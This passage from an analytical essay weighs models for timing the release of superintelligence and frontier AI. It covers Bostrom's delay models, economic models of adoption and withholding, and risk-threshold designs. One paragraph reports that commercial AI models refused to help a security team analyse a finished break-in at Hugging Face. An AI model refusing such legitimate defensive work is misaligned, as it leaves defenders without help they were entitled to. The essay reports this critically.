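| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years | 58.1% |

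Most of these delays are under ten years. The refinements matter most when safety progress is slow. With a 50% risk and 1% progress, the best delay ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on how people value the distant future. The last column is harder to accept because, in that same case, people who wait the recommended 4.4 years still launch with nearly a 48% chance of killing everyone.

Giving extra weight to the interests of the worse off shortens the best delay, though Bostrom doesn't calculate by how much. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from a cure, and many can't wait for better odds. The result would reverse if years beyond about 70 added little to a life, because the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects that view of later years, partly because in a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds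 would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

### Why hurry and then pause?

So far, research has made AI safer at a constant rate. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then test the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and use it to help with their work. They would solve the easiest problems first, so progress would soon slow.

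In one of his scenarios, the system already exists and launching it would carry a 20% risk. For the first three and a half months, research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year, to about 14%. Over the next year the rate is 25%, and the risk falls to about 10.5%. After that the rate is 5%, so another year would remove only half a percentage point. In the basic model, waiting a year at that level of risk is worthwhile only if it removes about two points. The best pause is therefore 1.3 years, even after all three refinements. If the risk starts at 5%, the best pause is three and a half months, and if it starts at 1%, the best choice is to launch at once.

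If the most productive safety research can't start until the system exists, it may be better to build the system sooner and then pause before launching it. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally take five years to build and the risk of launching today is 20%. If people could have the system immediately, they would do best to take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of the normal schedule.

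This advice depends on the assumed burst of safety progress, and nobody has measured such a burst for superintelligence. His calculation also counts only the risk of catastrophe at launch, so it treats the pause as safe. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that a dangerous system could do harm while researchers are still studying it.

Developers can improve on a fixed pause by testing the system and adjusting the launch date to the results. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly. People are better off in both cases because developers wait longest when the results are worst. But the tests he imagines usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

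### Pauses that backfire

A real pause is harder to control than a date in a model. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could do harm. Less scrupulous developers might take over, or AI might leap ahead once the pause ends. If the pause comes too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. A pause might also push work into secret or military programmes. And it might become permanent if the people in charge are healthy and comfortable and can always find a reason to wait a little longer.

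Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up some of its lead on safety work. It needs no new regulator, and it ends when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model when it is clearly ahead works similarly. But such a pause can't last longer than the lead, which Bostrom puts at a few months. A government moratorium or an international ban could last as long as the safety work takes, but he thinks it is more likely to become permanent or to push AI into military hands.

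He doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures is, so the list is a reason to design a pause carefully rather than evidence that pauses usually fail. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Leaving out future people

Bostrom's 2003 argument is the most obvious objection to his 2026 one. If future generations count, a few extra years of safety work are a small sacrifice. He planned to analyse that view in the 2026 paper too, but left it for later.

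In a web forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of someone who would kill anyone to avoid dying. The critic added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity might well be extinct. Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold the view, all things considered, but thinks it may be one part of a sensible morality and that working out what each part implies is useful. He also thinks it describes governments better than a view that gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

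The critic answered that governments do plan for people who don't exist yet, for instance when they store nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. This seems right, and it changes the result a great deal. In the earlier case of a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations could wait almost 11 years instead of eight months. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of about 19%.

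Even someone who cares only about humanity's survival wouldn't necessarily wait until superintelligence was certain to be safe, because other dangers continue in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares the danger of launching superintelligence with that of disasters it could prevent, such as an engineered plague. Waiting another year makes sense only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk that other dangers add. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and expects people who value only their own survival to accept more. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a year's wait has to remove only about 0.1 percentage points of risk from AI, compared with about two points in Bostrom's basic model.

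Supporters of Bostrom's approach doubt that people care so much about the distant future. One points to falling birth rates, weak action on climate change, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked plainly did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Another argument for the approach is that if future people counted equally, they could be so numerous that the eight billion alive today would hardly matter. But a supporter who makes this argument also concedes that the case for speed depends largely on the risk being low, which is a much weaker claim than the 97% figure suggests.

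### Preferences and consent

People also want things for others and for the world. Jan Kulveit, another participant in the forum discussion, mentioned wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world one understands. Bostrom replied that love for children favours waiting but love for ageing parents favours speed, so the two roughly cancel. He left the wish for the world to continue to his unwritten analysis of extinction. That is a large omission, because some parents alive today want grandchildren, and extinction would frustrate that wish whether or not unborn people count.

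The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes a similar complaint and adds one about consent. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree to superintelligence before anyone builds it, and he calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom's answer to Kulveit partly meets this criticism. A doctor can work out the odds of an operation and leave the decision to the patient, and the same calculation can inform a vote. But surgery is a poor comparison here, because each patient decides only for themselves, while launching superintelligence affects everybody, including those who refused.

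Häggström also worries that readers will take the paper as advice to rush ahead, and that Bostrom can then disown the advice by pointing to his stated assumptions. There is some reason for concern. *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a post about the paper on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprinted only the abstract, which mentions the person-affecting view but not the warning that the analysis supports no particular policy. Häggström also points out that an immediate launch is sometimes best under the model even at a 95% risk. In the basic model, this happens only if waiting would never make AI any safer. If research removed even 0.1% of the risk each year, the best delay would be about 17 years.

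### Killing most people to help a few

Bostrom says in a footnote that the chance of catastrophe can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. At the 97% limit, the first model therefore makes no distinction between a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, even though it leaves some survivors to have children.

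Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises average life expectancy, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also thinks that killing people at random may be worse than allowing technology to progress, even if the same number die. This is again the distinction between killing and letting die, which is doubtful here because somebody has to decide to launch the system. In his later models the recommended risks are lower, but the objection still applies, because few people would agree to the certain death of 18% of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

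Average life expectancy can also rise when most people gain nothing. Suppose superintelligence gave one person in ten a life expectancy of 1,400 years and left the others at 40. The average after the launch would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, so the same rule would accept a 77% risk of death for everyone, although nine people in ten had nothing to gain.

### If superintelligence adds only twenty years

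The result also depends on the assumption that superintelligence would give people very long lives. If it added only 20 years, the best delay with a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress would be nearly 11 years instead of eight months. Assuming lives longer than 1,400 years makes much less difference, since even endless life would shorten the delay by only about three months.

Medicine might also lengthen lives by slowing ageing without superintelligence, which would make waiting less dangerous. Bostrom suggests that if the rate of age-related decline fell by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, because those 50 years would carry less danger of death than ten years do now. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. He told critics that progress against ageing has been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which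 he sees as another reason to pause late rather than early.

His models also include only two outcomes, long life or death. Some critics fear a third, in which people survive under rulers or machines that treat them terribly. Including this outcome would favour a longer delay if safety work makes it less likely.

### What this means for a pause of weeks or months

In Bostrom's basic model, delaying superintelligence by one month is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points when the risk is low, or 0.1 points when it is near 50%. These figures are probably too high for short delays. The model uses a constant 1-in-40 annual chance of dying, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year. The true number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), because most people alive today will die decades from now. At the true rate, a month's delay is worthwhile if it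 lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about 0.06 points.

The correction can change whether waiting is justified. Suppose the risk is 1% and research is removing it at a rate of 70% a year. The first month of waiting removes about 0.1 percentage points of risk. That is too little to justify the wait in the basic model, but enough when the model uses the true death rate.

The same figures can be used in the break-even condition: b is about five million lives a month if superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, and H is eight billion. In the first section's example, a three-month pause saved an expected four million lives when all of humanity was at stake, which is as many as die in about 23 days. The pause is therefore worthwhile only if it postpones superintelligence by less than 23 days, rather than by the full three months.

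Most pauses under a safety framework probably delay superintelligence by much less time than the pause itself lasts. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days. If superintelligence were delayed by two and a half days, about 425,000 people would die in that time, and the pause would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.005 percentage points to be worthwhile. Delaying the release of a finished model while its developer goes on training others might not delay superintelligence at all. In that case, the people who lose out are those who could have used the model, and their loss doesn't depend on how many years superintelligence might add to human life.

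## What do economic models say about slower deployment and withheld release?

Bostrom's models measure gains in years of life. Economic models add income, uncertainty about harm, attackers who can get AI elsewhere, and competition between developers. Their recommendations range from adopting AI at once to waiting for decades, largely because they differ in their assumptions about what people learn or fix during the wait.

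### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the simpler of his two versions, society can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. (Jones made up the risk figure and chose a very high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt.) Society should stop when

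v = g / δ

- v is the value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption.
- g is the growth that one more year of AI brings.
- δ is the risk of extinction that one more year carries.

For an average American, v is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, g / δ is 10, so society should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. If the risk is 2%, g / δ is 5, which is already below v, so society should never switch the AI on.

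As people get richer, v rises because each further purchase adds less to their well-being, while they still have a whole life to lose. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, v reaches 10 after consumption has grown by 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4%.

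The poor therefore have more reason to gamble than the rich. In the 2% risk case, an average American should refuse. But if each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the last, someone who consumes half as much as that American has a v of only 2.5 and should accept.

In the second version, society either adopts AI for good or never does, and faces the risk of extinction once, at adoption. The cut-off is

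highest acceptable risk = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI)

Welfare is the well-being of everyone alive at each date, with later dates counting for less. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. These are the highest acceptable risks:

| Each doubling of consumption adds | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
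|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the last | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The middle row shows why even infinite wealth may justify little risk. Well-being cannot exceed 7, however rich people become, on a scale where death is 0 and an average American's life today is 6. Going from 6 to 7 would justify a one-in-seven risk if consumption would otherwise stay the same. But ordinary growth would bring people much of the way to 7 without AI, which halves the largest justifiable risk to about 7%.

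The value of longer lives has no such ceiling. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year (after allowing for births), and 1% of people die each year, so the weight of the future shrinks by 2% a year. Halving the death rate reduces this to 1.5%, which makes the whole future worth a third more. A 75% chance of that better future is worth as much as the original future with certainty, so society could accept a 25% risk before counting any gain in consumption. Bostrom's life-expectancy models allow high risks for a similar reason.

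Giving future generations more weight doesn't always favour caution here. When Jones lowers the 1% rate to −0.45%, the limit for infinite consumption in the middle row falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. If AI halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30% to 91%, because future people live longer too. The 91% figure is sensitive to the chosen rate, since a rate of zero would give about 52%.

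The weakest assumption is that waiting never makes AI safer. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling and only then apply his cut-offs. Adding a one-year wait to his equations shows that a risk can be low enough to accept and still be worth reducing first. Suppose adoption carries a 5% risk and would bring infinite consumption, with no change in the death rate. The risk is below the middle row's 7.1% limit, so society should adopt, but it would do better to wait a year if that lowered the risk to below about 4.8%. If AI would also halve the death rate, waiting would have to lower the risk to below about 4.4% to be worthwhile.

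Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, notes that Americans value avoiding a 1% risk of death at about $100,000 each, more than a year's output per person. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of national output a year on reducing existential risk from AI is justified, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

### The value of waiting to learn

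Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology whose productivity grows faster than the old one's, when society doesn't know whether it will prove disastrous. In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology by then can't switch back to the old one. Those sectors suffer damage of one to five times their output.

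Every year without a disaster is good news. The chance that the technology is disastrous falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 quiet years and to about 3% after 40. A sector that waits gives up some output, but it avoids getting stuck with a harmful technology, and it can still adopt later. It should adopt once

N − O > q × h × s × [V(O) + (D − 1) × V(N)]

- N and O are this year's output with the new and old technologies.
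- q is the chance that the new technology is disastrous, given that nothing has happened yet.
- h is the yearly chance that the disaster arrives, if there is going to be one.
- s is the chance that the sector can't switch back.
- D is the damage after a disaster, as a multiple of the new technology's output.
- V(O) and V(N) are the values of all future output, which equal this year's output divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate.

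The left side is the gain from adopting now rather than next year, and the right side is the probability that the sector gets stuck this year multiplied by everything it would then lose.

Take a sector where the damage would be twice the output, and suppose the new technology is already 10% more productive. If O is 1, the gain is 0.1. The discount rate is 4%, and the old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6%, the expected loss is

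0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × (1/0.02 + 1.1/0.014) ≈ 0.64,

so the sector should wait. If the new technology grows by 3.8%, the 0.014 becomes 0.002 and the expected loss rises to 3.0. Faster growth has made the case for waiting stronger.

This happens partly because the damage grows as the technology becomes more capable. Better language models could produce more convincing disinformation. Faster growth also moves more of the benefit into the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of it. In the break-even condition, a more productive technology raises b, the benefit forgone per month, but here it raises the harm by more. If the two technologies start out equally productive, the sector in the example should adopt after about 29 years at the slower growth rate and about 37 years at the faster one. Adoption across the whole economy takes roughly 40 years at the slower rate and almost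 60 at the faster one.

The advice to adopt better AI more slowly applies only to uses where a disaster would do more damage than the AI's output is worth. If the damage would be smaller, a sector that couldn't stop using the technology would still produce something of value, so faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

In this model, firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A government could tax each sector for the damage its firms don't expect to pay for. It could also ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and allow it elsewhere, much as a developer releases an AI model but blocks some of its uses.

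Acemoglu and Lensman's weakest assumption is that people learn about the danger over time at the same rate, no matter how widely the technology is used. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and studies the alternative, in which people discover harm only through use.

Suppose there are two periods, and full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each. There is a 25% chance that AI is harmful, in which case full use also does damage of 4 in each period. The expected net benefit in the first period is zero (1 − 0.25 × 4 = 0), but if everyone uses AI, people learn whether it is harmful. If they can then stop using it when it is, the expected benefit in the second period is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. Because people learn nothing by waiting, full use at once is the best policy.

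If they can't stop, full use has an expected value of zero, because the 25% chance of a net loss of 3 cancels the expected gain. The best policy is then to use AI in half the economy first. This has a 50% chance of revealing any harm and limits how much of the economy is locked into using AI if it proves harmful.

Researchers can study some of AI's dangers in unreleased models, which fits Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning. Other harms depend on how people respond to AI, such as whether students stop making an effort, and these fit the alternative that Gans studies.

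### When attackers can get the model elsewhere

Withholding a model may not keep its abilities from attackers. They might steal it, train a copy on its answers, or download a rival's model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* models a developer that has finished an AI system useful for both attack and defence. The developer can control access permanently, give the system to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publish at once with safeguards, or publish with almost none.

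In the main example, well-resourced attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a good enough substitute for the withheld model, and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After a year of withholding, the attackers have a 61% chance of having found one and the defenders have a 50% chance, so withholding has delayed the defenders more. But it has also kept the model from opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways of getting it.

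Giving defenders the model first creates a head start only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of that is

f / (f + a) × (1 − e^(−(f + a) × w))

- f is how fast the selected defenders work (1 divided by the average number of years they need).
- a is how fast attackers find a substitute, measured the same way.
- w is the length of the defenders' window, in years.

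In the example, the selected defenders need about five months (f is 2.5). A three-month window gives them a 42% chance of a head start, and a one-year window gives them 70%. An unlimited window would raise the chance only to about 72%, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. If defenders need two years and attackers need three months, their chance with a one-year window is 11%.

A head start also has to be worth what it costs:

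welfare = benefits − k × w − harm before release − harm after release − lasting losses

Here k is the cost of delay per year, and the lasting losses arise because nobody can recall published weights. With k at 0.1 (in arbitrary units), the best window is 1.72 years. Compared with publishing at once with safeguards, the equation gives these gains and losses:

| Effect of the window | Change in welfare |
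|---|---|
| Less harm (about 0.39 a year during the window, against 0.60 after release) | +0.26 |
| Lasting losses come later | +0.17 |
| Smaller benefits while most people lack the model | −0.22 |
| Cost of delay (0.1 × 1.72) | −0.17 |
| Total | +0.04 |

The window is only narrowly the best policy in this example, and a yearly cost of 0.13 instead of 0.1 would make a window of that length a mistake. Its length is not a useful guide either, because it is close to the two-year maximum the model allows. Permanent control does much worse than the other two policies.

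The best option depends on the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6%, the defenders' window in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and publishing with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. These shares depend on which values the combinations include, so they aren't probabilities. Widening the ranges of values raised the share for permanent control to 32.3%, and narrowing them cut it to 7.7%.

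Permanent control was best in 38.2% of cases where opportunistic misuse was most harmful, but in only 2.5% where it was least harmful. It also did better when well-resourced attackers were slow to find substitutes. If they already have a substitute, withholding the model leaves their abilities unchanged and deprives defenders of a tool. Withholding is then justified only if the benefit of preventing misuse by other people outweighs the loss to defenders.

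After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company's security team asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. Because the attack was already over, the refusals hindered only the defenders, though one incident can't show how often this happens.

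The model's weakest point is that its recommendations depend on speeds nobody has measured. The closest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. In July 2026 it found that the leading AI models with public weights performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That suggests substitutes can arrive quickly, though an attacker may need longer to put one to use. The equation also assumes that the developer eventually releases the weights. But most of the AI models that Anthropic and OpenAI held back in 2026 run on the companies' own servers, so the companies can withdraw them after release. Releasing these models would therefore cause smaller lasting losses, which reduces the gain from postponing those losses.

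### Two developers race to release

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) describes two competing firms that each develop a model and choose when to release it. Each model gets better and safer with time, but the firm that releases first wins 70% of the market. After t periods of development, a model's quality is 1 − e^(−t) and the harm from releasing it is (1 − quality)².

A firm with no rival would wait 2.40 periods, when further improvement no longer makes up for later revenue. With a rival, each firm is tempted to release slightly earlier than the other. This continues until leading is worth no more than following:

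0.7 × value of releasing at t = 0.3 × value of releasing at 2.40

In the model's solution, competing firms release at t = 0.38 periods. The best release time for society is 2.64 periods, when the harm from release is about 90 times smaller. Competition accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the gap between the two times, and the firms' disregard for harm to others accounts for the rest. That split depends on how much weight harm receives. If harm counted a hundred times as much, the best time would be about 4.3 periods, and competition would account for only about half of the gap.

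In this economic model, a minimum safety standard solves the problem if the regulator knows where to set it. A compulsory waiting period makes things worse if developers have to freeze their AI models while they wait, because each developer then declares its model finished sooner to keep its place in the queue. The wait helps if developers can keep improving their models. A law that requires a delay should therefore let safety work continue during it.

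The 70% share is doubtful for AI, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey suggested that the average user can easily swap one chatbot for another. If the first firm won only 55% of the market, the equation would give a release time of about 1.05 periods, still too early, but by much less. Each firm also releases only once in Qi's main model, whereas real developers can fix an AI model after release.

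### What has to happen during the wait

These models differ most over r, the term in the break-even condition for the share of the risk that a delay removes. In Jones's model, r is zero because the risk never changes. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, delay is worthwhile because people find out whether there is any danger. In the withholding model, delay is worthwhile only if defenders finish their work in time. In Qi's model, every extra period of development makes the product safer.

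| Model | What is delayed | Who decides | What people learn or fix meanwhile | What would reverse the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Adoption of AI by the whole society | An imagined planner for society | Nothing | If the risk is below the limit, adopt; but wait if a year of safety work would lower it by a few tenths of a percentage point |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Adoption, sector by sector | A planner, or firms that a government taxes or restricts | Whether the technology is disastrous | Go slowly, unless people can discover harm only through use and can undo it |
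| *Who Does Withholding Delay?* | Publication of a finished model's weights | The developer, judged by the effect on society | Selected defenders put protections in place | Give defenders a head start, unless attackers find substitutes much faster than defenders can work |
| Qi | Release by two competing developers | Each developer, or a regulator that sets a standard | The model gets better and safer | Release later, unless models improve faster after release than before it |

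## Should a safety threshold take benefits into account at all?

The economic models all weigh the benefits of AI against its risks. Most capability thresholds leave out the benefits, and some researchers think that is right.

Suppose a new model crosses its developer's threshold for known biological weapons. It would save 300 more lives a month than the best model people already have. With today's filters, a year of public use would carry a 0.01% chance of an attack that kills ten million people, or 1,000 expected deaths. Three more months of work on the filters would lower the chance to 0.002%, or 200 expected deaths. Waiting would therefore prevent 800 expected deaths but forgo saving 900 lives.

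### The case for weighing benefits

The break-even condition narrowly favours releasing this model now. A fixed limit of 0.005% would forbid that, at a net loss of 100 lives. Because the limit doesn't take usefulness into account, the loss would be greater for a more useful model. If the model would save 3,000 lives a month, the developer would still have to wait, failing to save 9,000 lives in order to prevent 800 expected deaths.

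Supporters of weighing also point out that every limit implies a tradeoff. Only a limit of zero would rule out deaths from attacks, and no useful model could meet it. A regulator who chooses 0.005% instead of 0.0005% has decided that the extra models allowed are worth up to 450 more expected deaths each. The public can challenge that decision only if the regulator states it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) states its own tradeoff in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. In 2001 it valued preventing a death at about £1 million, and higher for risks that people especially dread.

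Safety limits can vary enormously when the tradeoffs behind them are unstated. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of the limits that different industries and countries place on accidents that kill 1,000 people. The highest acceptable likelihood ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Some activities may deserve more tolerance because they are more useful, but few regulators seem to have compared costs and benefits systematically, and most appear to have copied limits from elsewhere.

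### The case for a fixed limit

Estimates of benefits are easy to inflate. In the earlier drug-discovery example, different assumptions gave estimates from 0.25 to 1,250 lives saved a month. The developer here has to claim only 267 to justify releasing now. An honest team might get 200 or 350 from the same evidence, and a company that stands to profit from the release has an incentive to choose 350.

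Koessler and her co-authors think a limit set in advance stops a company from deciding that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. They acknowledge that the company may also be tempted to produce a lower estimate, a pressure much like the one Karnofsky felt at Anthropic. But a company that weighs risks against benefits could skew its estimates of both.

Another objection is that the people at risk may not be the people who gain. An engineered germ could kill people in countries where the developer has no customers, and adding up lives saved and lost lets a cure in one place offset a death in another. Some rules for accepting risk depend instead on fairness, or on the consent of those affected. The objection is weaker if new medicines would reach the people an attack would endanger.

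Finally, a rule that a company can reopen under pressure may not bind it at all. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The third dropped the promise to pause. But Anthropic never weighed benefits under the first two versions, so leaving them out did not prevent this change. Anthropic dropped the promise because it could rewrite its own policy.

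These are good reasons not to let a developer decide alone how much its product is worth, but they don't show that the lives a model saves should count for less than the lives it endangers. In a footnote, Koessler and her co-authors suggest the compromise of counting benefits when setting a limit but not when applying it.

### Four existing designs

The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set air pollution limits that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled that the agency may not consider the cost of meeting those limits in setting them. The challengers, who included trucking companies and three states, argued that a very strict limit could itself harm health by closing industries and making people poorer. The Court called this "unquestionably true", but found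 that Congress had addressed it elsewhere in the law. For example, the agency could extend the deadline for a plant that was essential to public health and had no way to comply. *Resources*, an environmental policy magazine, responded by asking how disproportionate a burden Americans would bear for clean air.

Under this kind of limit, set at 0.005%, the developer would have to wait three months unless it won an exemption for users such as hospitals. The design has survived determined opposition because neither the agency nor the polluters can change the law. But one of the Court's reasons for excluding costs was that they affect health only indirectly. Withholding an AI model that helps doctors and drug researchers would affect health more directly, so that reason for ignoring its benefits is weaker.

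**Drug approval.** The FDA weighs each drug's benefits against its risks for a particular use. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep the drug from pregnant women. A regulator that judged the example model this way would compare 3,600 lives saved in a year with 1,000 expected deaths and approve the model. If the regulator also required the kind of evidence the FDA expects, it would have to refuse, because nobody has run a trial showing that the model saves 300 lives a month.

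Approval also depends on whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks, while the break-even condition compares releasing it now with waiting. If the model would save only 250 lives a month, a year's benefits would still be three times the expected deaths. But a three-month delay would prevent 800 deaths and forgo saving 750 lives, so waiting would be better. Anthropic's risk-benefit determinations also leave out the comparison with waiting.

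**British safety law.** HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces this design to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. A nuclear plant may not expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add.

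Suppose the upper limit for an AI model is a 0.05% chance of an attack. The example model is well below it, but the developer must still consider the three-month delay as a precaution. The delay would lose 900 lives and save 800. The loss is not grossly disproportionate to the gain, so the developer has to wait. If "grossly disproportionate" means losing more than three times as many lives as the delay saves, the developer could release immediately only if the model would save more than 800 lives a month.

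This result depends on treating the 900 lives as a cost. When a precaution increases some other danger, as when banning one solvent leads people to use a more hazardous one, HSE compares the two risks. If a patient's death because the model was unavailable counts as a risk of this kind, and both risks are given equal weight, the developer may release now. HSE's examples involve new or increased dangers rather than lost benefits, so the patients' deaths would probably count as a cost. A regulator that adopted this design for AI would need to decide in advance how to count such deaths.

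Under compassionate use, a seriously ill patient with no good alternative can get an unapproved drug outside a trial. In a declared emergency, the FDA can also authorise an unapproved product if its likely benefits outweigh its risks. It can later revoke the authorisation, as it did in June 2020 for hydroxychloroquine, which it had authorised for some COVID-19 patients in March.

In the example, this design would give vetted laboratories and hospitals the model immediately and make everyone else wait. If those users account for 200 of the 300 lives saved each month, the delay would lead to 300 deaths instead of 900. Even if their access carried a tenth of the risk of public release during those months, it would add only 25 expected deaths.

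| Design | Decision | Expected deaths from an attack | Lives forgone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-quality limit | Wait three months | 200 | 900 | 1,100 |
| Drug approval, if the regulator accepts the estimate of benefits | Release now | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| British safety law, if lives forgone count as a cost | Wait three months | 200 | 900 | 1,100 |
| Early access | Vetted users now, everyone else in three months | 225 | 300 | 525 |

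Early access does best here because most of the benefit comes from a small group whom the developer can identify. It would do much worse if the benefit were spread across millions of people. It also lacks one safeguard of compassionate use, where patients mainly risk their own health. A stolen laboratory login could endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Developers could copy the medical system more closely by letting users request access. A patient's doctor can ask for the drug, so the company doesn't have to know in advance who needs it.

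### What researchers propose for AI

Early access can be combined with a fixed limit if the limit applies to risk. A model crosses a capability threshold whether ten laboratories or ten million people use it. A risk threshold limits the likelihood of a given harm, so a restricted release might meet it even if a public release would not. Koessler and her co-authors recommend that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds. They say companies should, for now, rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a model, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable.

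Koessler and her co-authors would allow a higher limit where the benefits are greater. Maritime regulators have done something similar. They used aviation companies' revenue to estimate how much benefit society expects in return for each death, then applied the same ratio to shipping. Revenue is a poor measure of AI's benefits, since a scientific discovery made with AI may earn the model's developer almost nothing. Koessler and her co-authors would also let a developer keep a capability threshold that seems too lax if the capabilities are very beneficial. That would give the developer back some of the discretion that a fixed limit was supposed to remove.

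Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) are stricter in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They write that "intolerable risks are absolute" and that no benefit could justify them. Below that level, they want regulators to explain how to weigh benefits against risks. They would set limits conservatively, and earlier for biological weapons than for hacking, because defences against biological weapons take longer to build. Under its framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, Meta also weighs benefits only below a critical threshold, but it sets that threshold itself.

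An absolute limit is hard to define when the harm is human extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that the severity of extinction appears infinite, so even a negligible chance of it would rule out any release. The paper recommends the British principle to avoid this problem. The principle works only if regulators treat extinction as a very large but finite loss, because no precaution could be grossly disproportionate to an infinite one.

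An estimate of a model's harm can depend heavily on whether it counts the model's benefits. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates that cyberattacks would cause about $68 billion in expected harm a year if everyone could use a model as skilled at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. Its benchmark, based on California law, is $1 billion. The estimate includes the model's help to attackers but not to defenders. The total falls by more than half, to about $31 billion, if AI defences prevent three-quarters of the extra harm from common crimes such as phishing, but this is still far above the benchmark. Most of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, and the calculation leaves out everything the model does outside security.

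They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that nobody can check an estimate against experience. A regulator who adopted the 0.005% limit from the example would therefore have no reliable way to tell whether a model met it.

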